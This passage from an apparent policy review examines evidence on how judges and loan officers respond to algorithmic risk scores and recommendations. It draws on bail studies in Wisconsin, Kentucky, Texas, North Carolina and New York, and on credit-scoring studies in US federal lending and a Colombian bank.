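In both trials, the same judges decided cases with and without scores. Commissioner Hanson told the researchers that, as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing part of what it would have shown in odd-numbered cases, where he didn't see it. If he then acted on his guesses, the PSA influenced decisions in both groups, and the trial underestimated its effect. Assigning defendants instead of cases, as in Utah, keeps a judge from having seen the score of someone in the no-score group at an earlier arrest, but the judge can still learn from other defendants how the tool treats a pending charge.

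Imai and colleagues looked for such spillover in Dane County by testing whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with the PSA on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71), but the test is weak. They calculated that it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if going from no PSAs to all PSAs on the previous day multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. It also would not detect lessons the commissioner learned over months, since those would affect his decisions regardless of what had happened the day before.

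A trial can also mislead if judges respond differently to a score when they see it only half the time. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use the Dane County trial as their main example. They suggest that people like to decide all their cases the same way, so a judge who often has no score may ignore it even when it is there. In the simplest version of their model, a judge follows the recommendation only if the share of her past cases that came with one is above some threshold. If her threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the PSA in half of cases would find no effect, but she would follow every recommendation once the county showed it in all of them.

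A trial could also exaggerate the tool's lasting influence. Raji and Liu describe one judge who can act on only so many warnings and pays less attention as high scores accumulate, and another who loses trust as she sees the tool make mistakes. Both would see more scores after the trial than during it, so the tool would influence their decisions less than it did in the trial.

These are models, and neither trial shows that its judges behaved this way. A trial could test this by showing the PSA to some judges in a quarter of their cases and to others in nearly all of them. Dane County couldn't have done this because one commissioner heard almost every case.

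### Why the trials don't measure the weighing of risk

Neither trial can show whether the PSA changed how much weight judges gave to risk, because nobody recorded how risky the judges thought each defendant was. When the Dane County commissioner gave fewer signature bonds to defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, he may have thought them riskier or given the same risk more weight. He may also have been reluctant to depart from a printed recommendation when both lawyers had copies.

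He said he looked first at the missed-court score, paid less attention to the recommendation, and paid little attention to the violence flag. Yet signature bonds were 15 percentage points less common among flagged defendants when he had the printout. Greiner and colleagues suggest that he was reacting to the long criminal records that such defendants usually have, which the printout set out more clearly.

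The Utah result is evidence against civil rights groups' 2018 warning that showing judges a risk score would make them harsher in general. But the judges there also saw a recommendation, which usually favoured release. They could have given risk more weight than before and still released more people, if they concluded from the PSA that many defendants were safer than they had thought.

During the trial, Wisconsin law limited bail to the amount necessary to bring the defendant back to court. The rise in small cash bails among people with a high score for new arrests might mean that the printout led the commissioner to give future crime more weight than the law intended. But a pending charge, an old conviction and a recent missed court date raise both the new-arrest score and the missed-court score, so the commissioner may have been responding to the risk of a missed court date instead.

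## Bail before and after courts adopted risk scores

A randomised trial shows the effect of a risk score over a limited period. When courts adopt a score permanently, researchers can compare years of later records with those from before, but the cases weren't assigned at random. If cash bail falls after a court adopts a score, the score may be the cause, but the law that introduced it or a change in whom the police arrest could also explain the drop.

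### Kentucky's law of 2011

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011. It required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and it recommended release without cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared bail decisions and their outcomes before and after the law.

Within months of courts adopting risk scores, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger effect for defendants at low or moderate risk, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

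In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised the release rate of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. After the law took effect, the rate rose by only 4 points. Judges often set cash bail despite the recommendation, and some of the defendants released without cash bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

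Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime before trial both increased. Supporters of risk scores had hoped the scores would help judges choose better whom to release, so that they could release more people without these increases. The Kentucky result looks more like the effect of judges becoming a little more lenient.

The law made many other changes at the same time. It was about 150 pages long, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), and one part required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Judges would probably have released most of the people no longer arrested, so their absence would lower the release rate among the remaining defendants. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore understate how much more lenient judges had become.

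The fading is also hard to interpret because part of it happened under a different tool. Kentucky began using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*.

### An overnight start in Texas

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studies Travis County, Texas, which introduced its risk assessment policy overnight. Defendants who came in just before the policy began should resemble those who came in just after, so a sudden change in bail decisions at that date probably came from the policy. Economists call this design a regression discontinuity.

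Bonds that require no money became 6.5% more common and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. These percentages are relative to the earlier rates, so if half of defendants had been getting such bonds, a 6.5% increase would raise the share to about 53%. The policy did not increase violent crime before trial, although there was suggestive evidence that nonviolent crime rose.

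The sharp start makes the initial drop in detention more convincing than Kentucky's result. It is much less useful for explaining why the drop faded, because a comparison across several months also picks up changes in the season, the caseload and the judges on duty. Judges may have stopped paying attention to the scores, or something else may have pushed detention back up while the scores continued to hold it down.

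Still, the effect shrank in both states. Two of the models that Raji and Liu proposed for randomised trials would predict this. In one, judges tire of warnings, and in the other, they lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. Old habits would explain the decline just as well. Court records show only what judges decided, so they aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Most of the change came too early in Mecklenburg County

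Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the PSA in 2014, along with other changes in pretrial policy. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the research organisation MDRC, compared what followed with an estimate of what would have happened without the changes. It found less cash bail, more releases on a written promise or an unsecured bond, and fewer people in jail. It found no evidence that missed court dates or new charges increased, even though a larger share of defendants faced felony charges than before. Guilty pleas and convictions also fell, perhaps because people who had already been released had less reason to plead guilty to get out.

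MDRC examined the point in each case when release conditions changed. Most of the change came at a step before anyone had completed the PSA report, so the report could have had at most a small effect on how judges set conditions. The county's other reforms must have caused most of the change, although the dates alone would have suggested that the PSA did.

The study also can't show what happens when judges see a score for the first time, because Mecklenburg County had been using a different risk assessment before 2014.

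Long-run records are good evidence of whether a change lasts and how a particular court fits a new tool into its routines. They rarely show by themselves whether the score or the accompanying policy caused the change. Researchers need another fact to tell which did, such as the order of steps in Mecklenburg County, and Kentucky offers a better one.

### A recommendation without a new score

Kentucky's judges already had access to defendants' risk levels before the 2011 law. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up points from a checklist, and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was "low" (0 to 5 points), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 to 24), but not the number of points. From June 2011 the officer had to report the level, and the law recommended no cash bail for low and moderate risk. A judge could override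 the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The method for calculating the score stayed the same throughout, so Albright uses this to test whether a recommendation changes a judge's decisions when the judge already knows the risk. Her data cover about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013 and exclude the offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests.

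About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges allowed release without cash bail in only 32% of cases. To match that practice, the legislature would have needed to recommend release only for scores below 4. It set the cutoff at 14 instead. The choice of cutoff depended on how much risk to accept, which could not be determined from the scores.

Albright first compared defendants who scored below 14 points with those who scored above, for whom the law made no recommendation. Decisions without cash bail rose by 15 percentage points in the lower-scoring group relative to the higher-scoring group, from a starting rate of 31%. High-risk defendants saw no similar increase.

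She then compared defendants on either side of the dividing line. Those with 13 points and those with 14 are nearly the same risk, but only those with 13 got a recommendation. The officer also called the first group "moderate" and the second "high", and prior felony convictions were more common just above the line. Both differences existed before the law too, so subtracting the gap between the groups before the law from the gap after it should remove their effect.

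| | Extra decisions without cash bail just below the line | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | Risk label, prior felonies |
| After the law | 12.7 points | Risk label, prior felonies, recommendation |
| Difference | 6.2 points | Recommendation |

Only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 avoided cash bail after the law, so the effect of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40%.

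However, officers didn't have to mention the risk level before June 2011, so for some judges the law introduced the label and the recommendation together. Albright estimates how often judges already used the label by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to the label the same way whenever they hear it, they must have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

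In the other 20% of cases, the label was new. The effect of the recommendation alone is therefore:

recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high"

Before the law, the whole gap at that line was 6.5 points, so the label's effect can't be more than 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points. The recommendation therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, which Albright reports as a 30–40% increase for defendants near the line. In the March 2024 version, Albright put the increase at 50%.

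This range understates the uncertainty because it treats the measured gaps as exact. The data from before the law cover less than three months, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points could easily be chance. If judges had used the label in only half of cases before the law, the same calculation would put the low end of the recommendation's effect at zero.

Albright's second check doesn't depend on that estimate. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges would have known their risk was low without the label. Their rate of release without cash bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. A better estimate of risk could not have contributed to this rise, though some other provision of the law favouring leniency in minor cases could have.

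Studies in other settings found similar results. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines that officials had miscalculated. Sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations, even though the errors contained no information about the offender. She also cites Hausman's finding that releases by US immigration authorities fell by half after their tool stopped recommending release. However, the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so that study can't isolate the effect of the recommendation.

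### Cover from blame

Why would a judge follow a recommendation based on something she already knew? Albright suggests that it protects her if the decision goes wrong. In her model, a judge worries about criticism. A released defendant who commits a crime makes the judge look careless, while nobody can ever show that a defendant in jail would have behaved well. The judge sets cash bail when:

chance that bail leads to jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone < chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of being blamed

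Suppose cash bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and the judge rates the harm of jailing him at 2. The left side is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If he has a 20% chance of misconduct and she rates the blame she would face for it at 8, the right side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so she sets cash bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. She can point to the law if he commits a crime, so her rating for blame falls to 4. The right side falls to 0.8 and she releases him, although she still thinks his risk is 20%.

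In Green and Chen's terms, the judge perceives the same risk as before but weighs it differently. They considered it implausible that a score would have this effect, because scores do change people's estimates of risk. It is much more plausible that a recommendation given after the score would have it.

Albright's evidence shows that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but not that fear of blame was the reason. The recommendation was part of a state law, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should. Overriding it also took a little effort because judges had to give a reason. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which people are reluctant to depart from a default, predicts the same increase.

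Some evidence from elections supports the idea that judges follow the tool to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. An opponent can easily criticize a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice. But this result doesn't settle the matter either, because a nervous judge might jail more high-risk defendants before an election even without a tool.

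In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores selectively, citing high ones to justify punitive decisions. The judges were under pressure from heavy caseloads, few resources, public scrutiny, and a legal duty both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions.

Interviews can't show how often this happens, or whether a judge would have decided differently without the score. If the score only supplies a reason for a decision the judge has already made, it may not affect the defendant at all. It would still make the court record misleading, because a reader would think the score had mattered. The opposite problem arose in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court relied on a judge's assurance that the score had not mattered.

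Judges also differ from one another. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia judges about risk assessment in sentencing and found them divided. Sentencing records showed that the judges' use of it also varied widely.

### How often New York City judges follow the tool

New York City's Release Assessment predicts only whether a defendant will return to court. It gives a score from 0 to 25, with higher scores for defendants more likely to return, and recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares these recommendations with judges' decisions at 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023.

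| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judge released | Judge followed a recommendation to release | Judge followed a recommendation against release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% | 75% |

("Release" in the table means release on recognizance. A judge who followed a recommendation against it chose supervised release, cash bail or remand.)

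When the tool recommended release in a violent felony case, judges set bail or ordered remand 41% of the time and chose supervised release 29% of the time. Judges followed 48% of release recommendations for violent felony assault, but only 11% for firearm and weapons charges.

How often judges followed the tool's release recommendations also varied by borough. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of them and judges in Brooklyn 58%, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed between 39% and 43%. Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice, which suggests that they were more lenient in general rather than especially attentive to the tool. Goh and colleagues note that prosecutors' policies may explain part of the difference, since each borough has its own district attorney.

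The city's judges have also followed the tool's recommendations less often over time. Goh and colleagues cite earlier research which found that judges followed 44% of release recommendations for violent felonies in early 2020, shortly after the city introduced the current version. That share fell to 33% by the end of the year and was 30% in 2023. This resembles the fading in Kentucky and Texas, but here the pandemic and a new state bail law arrived at almost the same time as the tool.

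Goh and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether judges looked at the tool at all. For violent felony defendants, judges' decisions matched 30% of the tool's recommendations to release and 96% of those against. A judge who never opened the report and released 25% of these defendants at random would have matched 25% and 75%, so judges agreed with the tool more often than chance would produce. But judges read the same criminal records that the tool counts, and they could have reached the same decisions without it.

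Goh and colleagues also conclude that judges "overrated" prior convictions, missed court dates and unstable housing. Judges released people with these problems less often, even when the tool had already counted the problems and still recommended release. The conclusion is slightly too strong, because people recommended for release have a range of scores. Among them, someone with an old warrant may still be less likely to attend court than someone with a clean record.

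The size of judges' response to the scores is harder to defend. In violent felony cases, judges released 39% of defendants with a perfect score and 29% of those with a score of 23 or 24, a difference of ten percentage points. In a separate study of released defendants, 96% of those with a perfect score attended every court date, only three points more than the 93% of those with a score of 23 or 24.

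These attendance figures cover only people whom judges released. Of the people charged with violent felonies, judges release a minority on recognizance, and they may be good at identifying those who will return to court.

Many judges were probably considering danger rather than attendance. New York law does not let them set bail because they think a defendant is dangerous, yet they followed the tool least often for weapons charges. One study that Goh and colleagues cite found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to come to court. A judge who sets bail for such a person may accept the tool's prediction about his attendance but worry about a shooting. The confusion comes partly from the statute, which also requires judges to consider any history of using or possessing a firearm and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

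An override can therefore mean that the judge sees a different level of risk, cares about a different kind of risk, or is less willing to accept the same risk. Override rates don't distinguish between these reasons.

### Do the overrides protect anyone?

Judges' discretion to overrule a tool is valuable if they have information that the tool lacks. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), compared judges who often follow release recommendations with judges who rarely do. Fifteen percent of judges followed fewer than 40% of the recommendations, and 22% followed more than 70%. Judges' age, previous occupation and district predicted some of this variation, but the researchers could not explain half of it with anything they observed about the judges.

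Judges with high rates of agreement with the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates, but the recidivism rate among the defendants assigned to them was no different. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without affecting public safety by following the tool more often.

RAND compared different judges and didn't test what happens when a judge changes her practice. For example, judges who choose to follow the tool may also be better at setting conditions of release, and a reluctant colleague who copied their release rate might not get the same results. The finding also fits poorly with the results in Kentucky, where more releases came with more crime and more missed court dates. RAND's main result concerns recidivism, so it doesn't rule out an increase in missed dates.

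*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges release the right people, rather than how many they release. It studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Judges there often override the recommendation, both to detain people it would release and to release people it would detain.

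The researchers would compare a judge who releases 70 of every 100 defendants with an algorithm that also releases 70, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. If the defendants she releases miss court or get arrested less often than the algorithm's would, her overrides have improved accuracy. Because both release the same number, a judge can't do better just by being stricter.

The judge detained some of the 70 people whom the algorithm would release, so how they would have behaved on release can't be observed. Angelova and colleagues estimate this from the results of other judges in the city, to whom the court assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending this trend suggests that misconduct would be 14% if a judge released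 everyone below that score. The researchers repeat this for many cut-off scores to match each judge's own release rate.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" finds that 90% of the judges it studied do worse than the algorithm when they override it. Misconduct is on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than if the algorithm had chosen which people to release and released the same number. Nearly 70% of the judges make overrides that are no better than random.

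The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They override it about as often as their colleagues do, and for defendants who look similar on paper, so they seem to do better because of how they use information the tool lacks. In a survey, they said they considered defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources important, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address and set cash bail more often.

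Judges also overreacted to individual cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges reacted less. They did not differ from the weaker judges in experience or political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

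These results depend on extrapolating to release rates that few or no judges reach. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got similar answers. They also assume that judges should care only about missed court dates and new arrests, as that city's law requires. They would therefore count it as a mistake if a judge released a single mother instead of a slightly safer man for her children's sake.

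The Dane County trial judged the tool by the county's strict grid, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate. This difference may explain why their findings seem to contradict the trial, where the tool alone would have made more errors than the commissioner.

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so their method also leaves out the effect that most concerned Green and Chen. If a score made every judge more risk-averse, release rates would fall, and they would compare each judge with a stricter algorithm.

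### The same recommendation for Black and white defendants

Judges in Kentucky departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Albright reports this in slides for a paper that came after her 2019 study of the question, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Stevenson described a similar finding to Criminal Legal News, saying that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk when he was Black.

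New York's violent felony cases show the same pattern on a larger scale.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release on recognizance | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judge followed that recommendation | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail or ordered remand instead | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The 17-point gap between Black and white defendants in the second row shrinks to 9 points after Goh and colleagues control for charge, criminal record, housing, borough and other factors. About half of the gap therefore comes from judges penalising things that are more common among Black defendants. The rest could reflect racial bias or case details missing from the data, such as how serious an assault was.

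The first part of this gap closely resembles a finding from Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, in which laypeople online also gave extra weight to criminal history that the tool had already counted. The RAND researchers likewise found that judges who depart from recommendations often penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. The experiment differs on the second part of the gap, since race itself did not explain participants' departures once Green and Chen took those facts into account.

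Judges who override the tools unequally may have been just as unequal before, so only a comparison with decisions made without the tools can show whether the tools made things worse. Stevenson found that Kentucky's law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different regional trends. MDRC also found no effect in Mecklenburg County.

Stevenson's allowance for regional trends matters a good deal. Suppose that after the law takes effect, judges in a mostly white county raise release without cash bail from 40% to 60%, while judges in a mostly Black county stay at 40%. Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, but a racial gap opens across the state. If the counties' release rates diverged for reasons unrelated to the law, a researcher should remove that gap from the estimate. If the law caused the divergence, the gap is one of its effects, and removing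 it hides that Black defendants benefited less.

None of these courts clearly shows the wider racial gap that Green and Chen's 2021 simulation produced. Their tool gave Black defendants higher risk scores on average, so a stronger response to risk would widen the gap. New York's tool recommends release for almost equal shares of Black and white defendants, so a judge who followed it more closely would treat the two groups more alike. Consistent with this, RAND's comparison found smaller racial disparities among judges who follow the tool more often.

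The same advice could have a different effect elsewhere. Goh and colleagues suggest that New York's tool may differ from those known to rate Black defendants as riskier because it predicts court attendance, while those tools predict new arrests. In Mecklenburg County, the PSA was more likely to rate Black defendants as high-risk. If judges there followed it more closely, the racial gap might narrow or widen, depending on how unequal their own decisions would have been.

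## Scoring and the decisions of real loan officers

The laboratory finding on government loans is based entirely on laypeople. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a US federal agency that lends homeowners money to repair disaster damage, has used their credit scores for years. It was probably already an exception in 2021, when Green and Chen knew of no government that used risk assessments to allocate home improvement loans.

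### A public lender that uses credit scores

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), SBA relies on the score to judge whether an applicant's credit history is acceptable. The score also helps determine whether the applicant is eligible, how much processing the application needs, and whether the applicant could probably borrow elsewhere. The last of these sets the interest rate. SBA designed the process to turn down applications quickly if the credit history is clearly unacceptable or the applicant has little ability to repay. Strong credit can also speed approval. Under a 2014 change described in SBA's *Disaster Assistance Loan Program; Disaster Loan Credit and Collateral Requirements* (2016), the agency may accept good credit as evidence of ability to repay, without examining the applicant's cash flow.

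According to an older SBA report, a loan officer made each credit decision and a supervisor reviewed it. SBA now also refuses some applications automatically, which leaves officials little room for judgment in those cases. A credit score also ranks people by how they handle debt in general, whereas Green and Chen estimated the chance of default on a particular type of loan. Still, SBA lending is the closest real case to the one they simulated.

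Their statement is more accurate for ordinary home improvement loans. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures these loans under its Title I programme, and according to LexBlog, lenders don't have to run Title I loans through FHA's scorecard.

### Guaranteed loans, where a private lender decides first

In other federal programmes, a private lender makes the loan and the government covers some or all of the loss if the borrower defaults. Scores are common in these programmes, but the person who reads them is often not a government official.

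| Programme | What the tool produces | Who sees it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHA-insured mortgages | "Accept" or "Refer" | Private lender | Private lender, under FHA rules |
| USDA-guaranteed rural mortgages | "Accept", "Refer" or "Refer with Caution" | Private lender and USDA | Lender's underwriter, then USDA |
| SBA 7(a) small business loans, to February 2026 | Business credit score | Private lender and SBA | Private lender, after SBA's screening |
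| The same loans since March 2026 | Score from the lender's own model, if it uses one | Private lender, which records it in the file | Private lender, under SBA rules |
| SBA disaster loans | Credit score | SBA | SBA |

*TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from HUD, the department that includes FHA, explains the first of these tools. "Accept" means that FHA will normally insure the mortgage without a manual review, while "Refer" means that an authorised underwriter must review the application. Lenders are not allowed to approve or refuse anyone on the score alone. But approving a "Refer" takes more work, so a lender who turns such applicants away may be trying to avoid the paperwork rather than the risk.

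FHA can also change how cautious the tool is. In a notice about sending more mortgages to manual review, FHA (2019) said it was preparing further changes to keep "a better balance of managing risk and fulfilling its mission". This was a public decision about how much risk to accept, unlike the unnoticed change that Green and Chen feared.

USDA required lenders to use its Guaranteed Underwriting System (GUS) from May 2022. The rule states that the system does not replace an experienced underwriter's judgment (USDA 2022). The system also can't assess whether an applicant's income is dependable, and the USDA handbook leaves that judgment to the underwriter. USDA's *Successful GUS Submissions Training* tells lenders not to refuse a loan solely because of the system's risk evaluation, though a "Refer" result requires a full set of documents. USDA staff make the final decision, but only on applications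 that a private lender's underwriter has chosen to submit. They check each application against the rules and either commit to the guarantee or deny it.

SBA's 7(a) programme guarantees business loans. Until this year, the agency screened loans of up to $350,000 with a commercial score from 0 to 300. Nav's *SBA to sunset FICO SBSS for small loans* reports that SBA raised the minimum score from 140 to 155 in October 2020 and to 165 in June 2025. A business below the minimum received a fuller review rather than an automatic refusal.

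SBA stopped supplying the score on 1 March 2026, so each lender now chooses its own scoring model and cutoff. SBA said it wanted to let lenders use their existing models and to streamline small loans, according to *SBA to Eliminate SBSS Scoring System, 7(a) Connect Call on Tues 1/20* (Coleman, 2026). Under SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), a lender may use its own model if its federal regulator permits the model, the lender uses it for similar loans without a guarantee, and the model doesn't rely solely on consumer credit scores. The lender must record the score and the range it considers acceptable. It must also check two months of bank activity and show that the business's operating cash flow is at least 1.10 times its debt payments.

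### A new score for loan committees in Colombia

The most informative trial with professional lenders was at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to small businesses averaged less than $1,300. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, randomly assigned 1,421 applications at eight branches over four months. The branch manager, the loan officer who had visited the business, and one or two credit specialists judged each application as a committee.

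In the control group, the committee decided without the bank's new risk score. In one treatment group, it saw the score from the start. In the other, it made an interim decision first, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards, and could then change that decision. The score used only facts already in the file, so the committee could have learned the same information by reading the file carefully.

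Committees could approve a loan, reject it, ask for more information or refer it to a regional manager. Without the score, they failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. The score reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points. Committees with the score also spent about 46 seconds longer per application, compared with an average of 4.7 minutes without it, mostly on applications that would have taken a long time anyway.

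In the interim group, about three quarters of the increase in decisions came before the committee saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly through incentives. Committee members may have tried harder because a colleague could soon compare their judgment with the score, or felt safer deciding because they could later use the score to justify their decision. The trial's results fit both explanations. Either way, expecting a score can change a decision before anyone sees the score, an effect Green and Chen could not have detected in their experiment.

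Rejections became more common, as in the laboratory, but there were few of them. The published percentages imply one rejection among 298 decisions without the score and about 15 among 1,021 with it. If the score had no effect, the control group would still have one rejection or none about 9% of the time. The share of applications that ended in a loan didn't fall (+0.2 points, standard error 2.4). Paravisini and Schoar infer that without the score, a manager, or the committee at a second meeting, would have rejected the same people. The size of approved loans didn't change, so the committees weren't being more cautious by lending less to each borrower.

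Committees also seem to have learned to guess the score. In the first month, the share of applications they decided was 8 percentage points higher with the score than without it, but by the third month the difference had disappeared. Because the control group was no longer a clean comparison, Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones outside the trial. The trial branches made 2.7% fewer loans, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% fewer loans to 6% more, a range that just includes the 10% cut attributed to greater risk aversion in the laboratory simulation.

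Paravisini and Schoar say the score improved loan quality. In the comparison between branches, defaults fell by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 9.5%, and average returns rose by 1.5 percentage points. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, and defaults did not fall significantly in the randomised comparison. The evidence that the score did not harm loan quality is stronger than the evidence that it helped.

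### Letting lenders move the machine's number

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a trial with 428 trade creditors, which are suppliers that let business customers pay later. Credit2B, a credit information company on whose advisory board Costello served, gave every creditor a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Half the creditors also got a slider that started at the recommended limit, which they could move up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information".

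Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit between customers without extending more in total. Their average increase was much larger than their average cut, so they presumably made more cuts than increases. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of other lenders' customers, but only among very opaque firms, which had neither public accounts nor social media. When competing for a customer, lenders with the slider took on more credit risk and won more future orders.

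Costello and colleagues interpret the last result as a sign that people pursue several aims while the model predicts only one outcome. A loan that looks like a mistake on credit risk alone may be a sensible way to win future sales. A public loan officer who approves a risky applicant because the applicant's roof is leaking would also seem mistaken to anyone who counted only defaults.

The trial shows that professional lenders will depart from a score in both directions when the software makes it easy. Both groups saw scores, so the trial can't establish whether scores make lenders more risk-averse.

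### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent field studies mostly examine whether loan officers add anything to an algorithm. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study a company that lends to small businesses. They find that loan officers add more profit to the AI's recommendations when they use more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a model, and less when their own interests conflict with the lender's. Slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, describe a lender in Zhejiang, China, where people decided alone from 2016 to 2020, the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since decided with the AI's advice. Comparing the first and third periods would come closer to Green and Chen's question, but the pandemic and a new generation of software came between those periods.

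Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment on how loan officers use AI advice. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the officers' decisions were more accurate and fairer when he encouraged them to evaluate recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This result compares two ways of using advice, so it doesn't show how the advice itself affected the officers' caution.

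*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised trial in car lending that compared human and algorithmic underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates, and its advantage was larger on risky and complex loans. But the algorithm replaced the underwriter, so nobody had to weigh a score against anything else.

None of these studies shows the rise in risk aversion that Green and Chen report, but they can't rule it out either, because they didn't measure how risky the lenders thought each applicant was. The committees in Colombia could have become more cautious without changing their lending if the score also lowered their estimates of risk, which is how Green and Chen explain their own loan result. That seems unlikely at BancaMia, though. Committee members' bonuses depended on repayment, so they probably knew much better than the laypeople how often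 borrowers defaulted. Some control files contained a credit bureau's score, so the trial partly measured the effect of adding a second score.

Experience alone may not protect loan officers from the effect. Green and Chen cite research in which financial professionals were more susceptible than laypeople to loss aversion and to prompts about risk. In that research, professionals with longer experience were no less influenced by the prompts.

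### The cost of refusing the wrong person

Private and public lenders should respond differently to the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns $1,000 if a borrower repays and loses $5,000 if he defaults. It gains on average when:

(1 − risk of default) × $1,000 > risk of default × $5,000

The bank should lend at any risk below about 17%. A public programme might earn no interest but value the repaired home at $2,000, whether or not the borrower later defaults. It should lend whenever its expected loss, the risk × $5,000, is less than $2,000, which means at any risk below 40%. The bank is therefore right to refuse an applicant with a 30% risk, but the programme should lend to him.

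A bank also loses money by being too cautious, and BancaMia's committee members had a personal reason to lend because their bonuses rose with the number and size of loans. A government official whose pay doesn't depend on lending lacks that incentive. The government programme's accounts show defaults but usually not the harm to people it refuses. The official is therefore in much the same position as a judge who is blamed for bad releases but never for needless detentions.

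High refusal rates may have causes other than excessive caution. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that outcomes for SBA disaster loans tended to be worse in communities with more low-income or Black residents. SBA replied that survivors had to apply for a loan before they could qualify for a grant from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, so some may have preferred a quick refusal. A researcher would have to separate those applicants from people who wanted the loan.

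### A trial in a public loan office

To test Green and Chen's claim, researchers would need to study officers who decide real applications to a public programme, such as SBA's disaster loans or USDA's home repair loans, and show a risk score to only some of them. The Colombian committees learned to guess the score within about two months, so it would be better to randomise officers or whole offices than individual applications.

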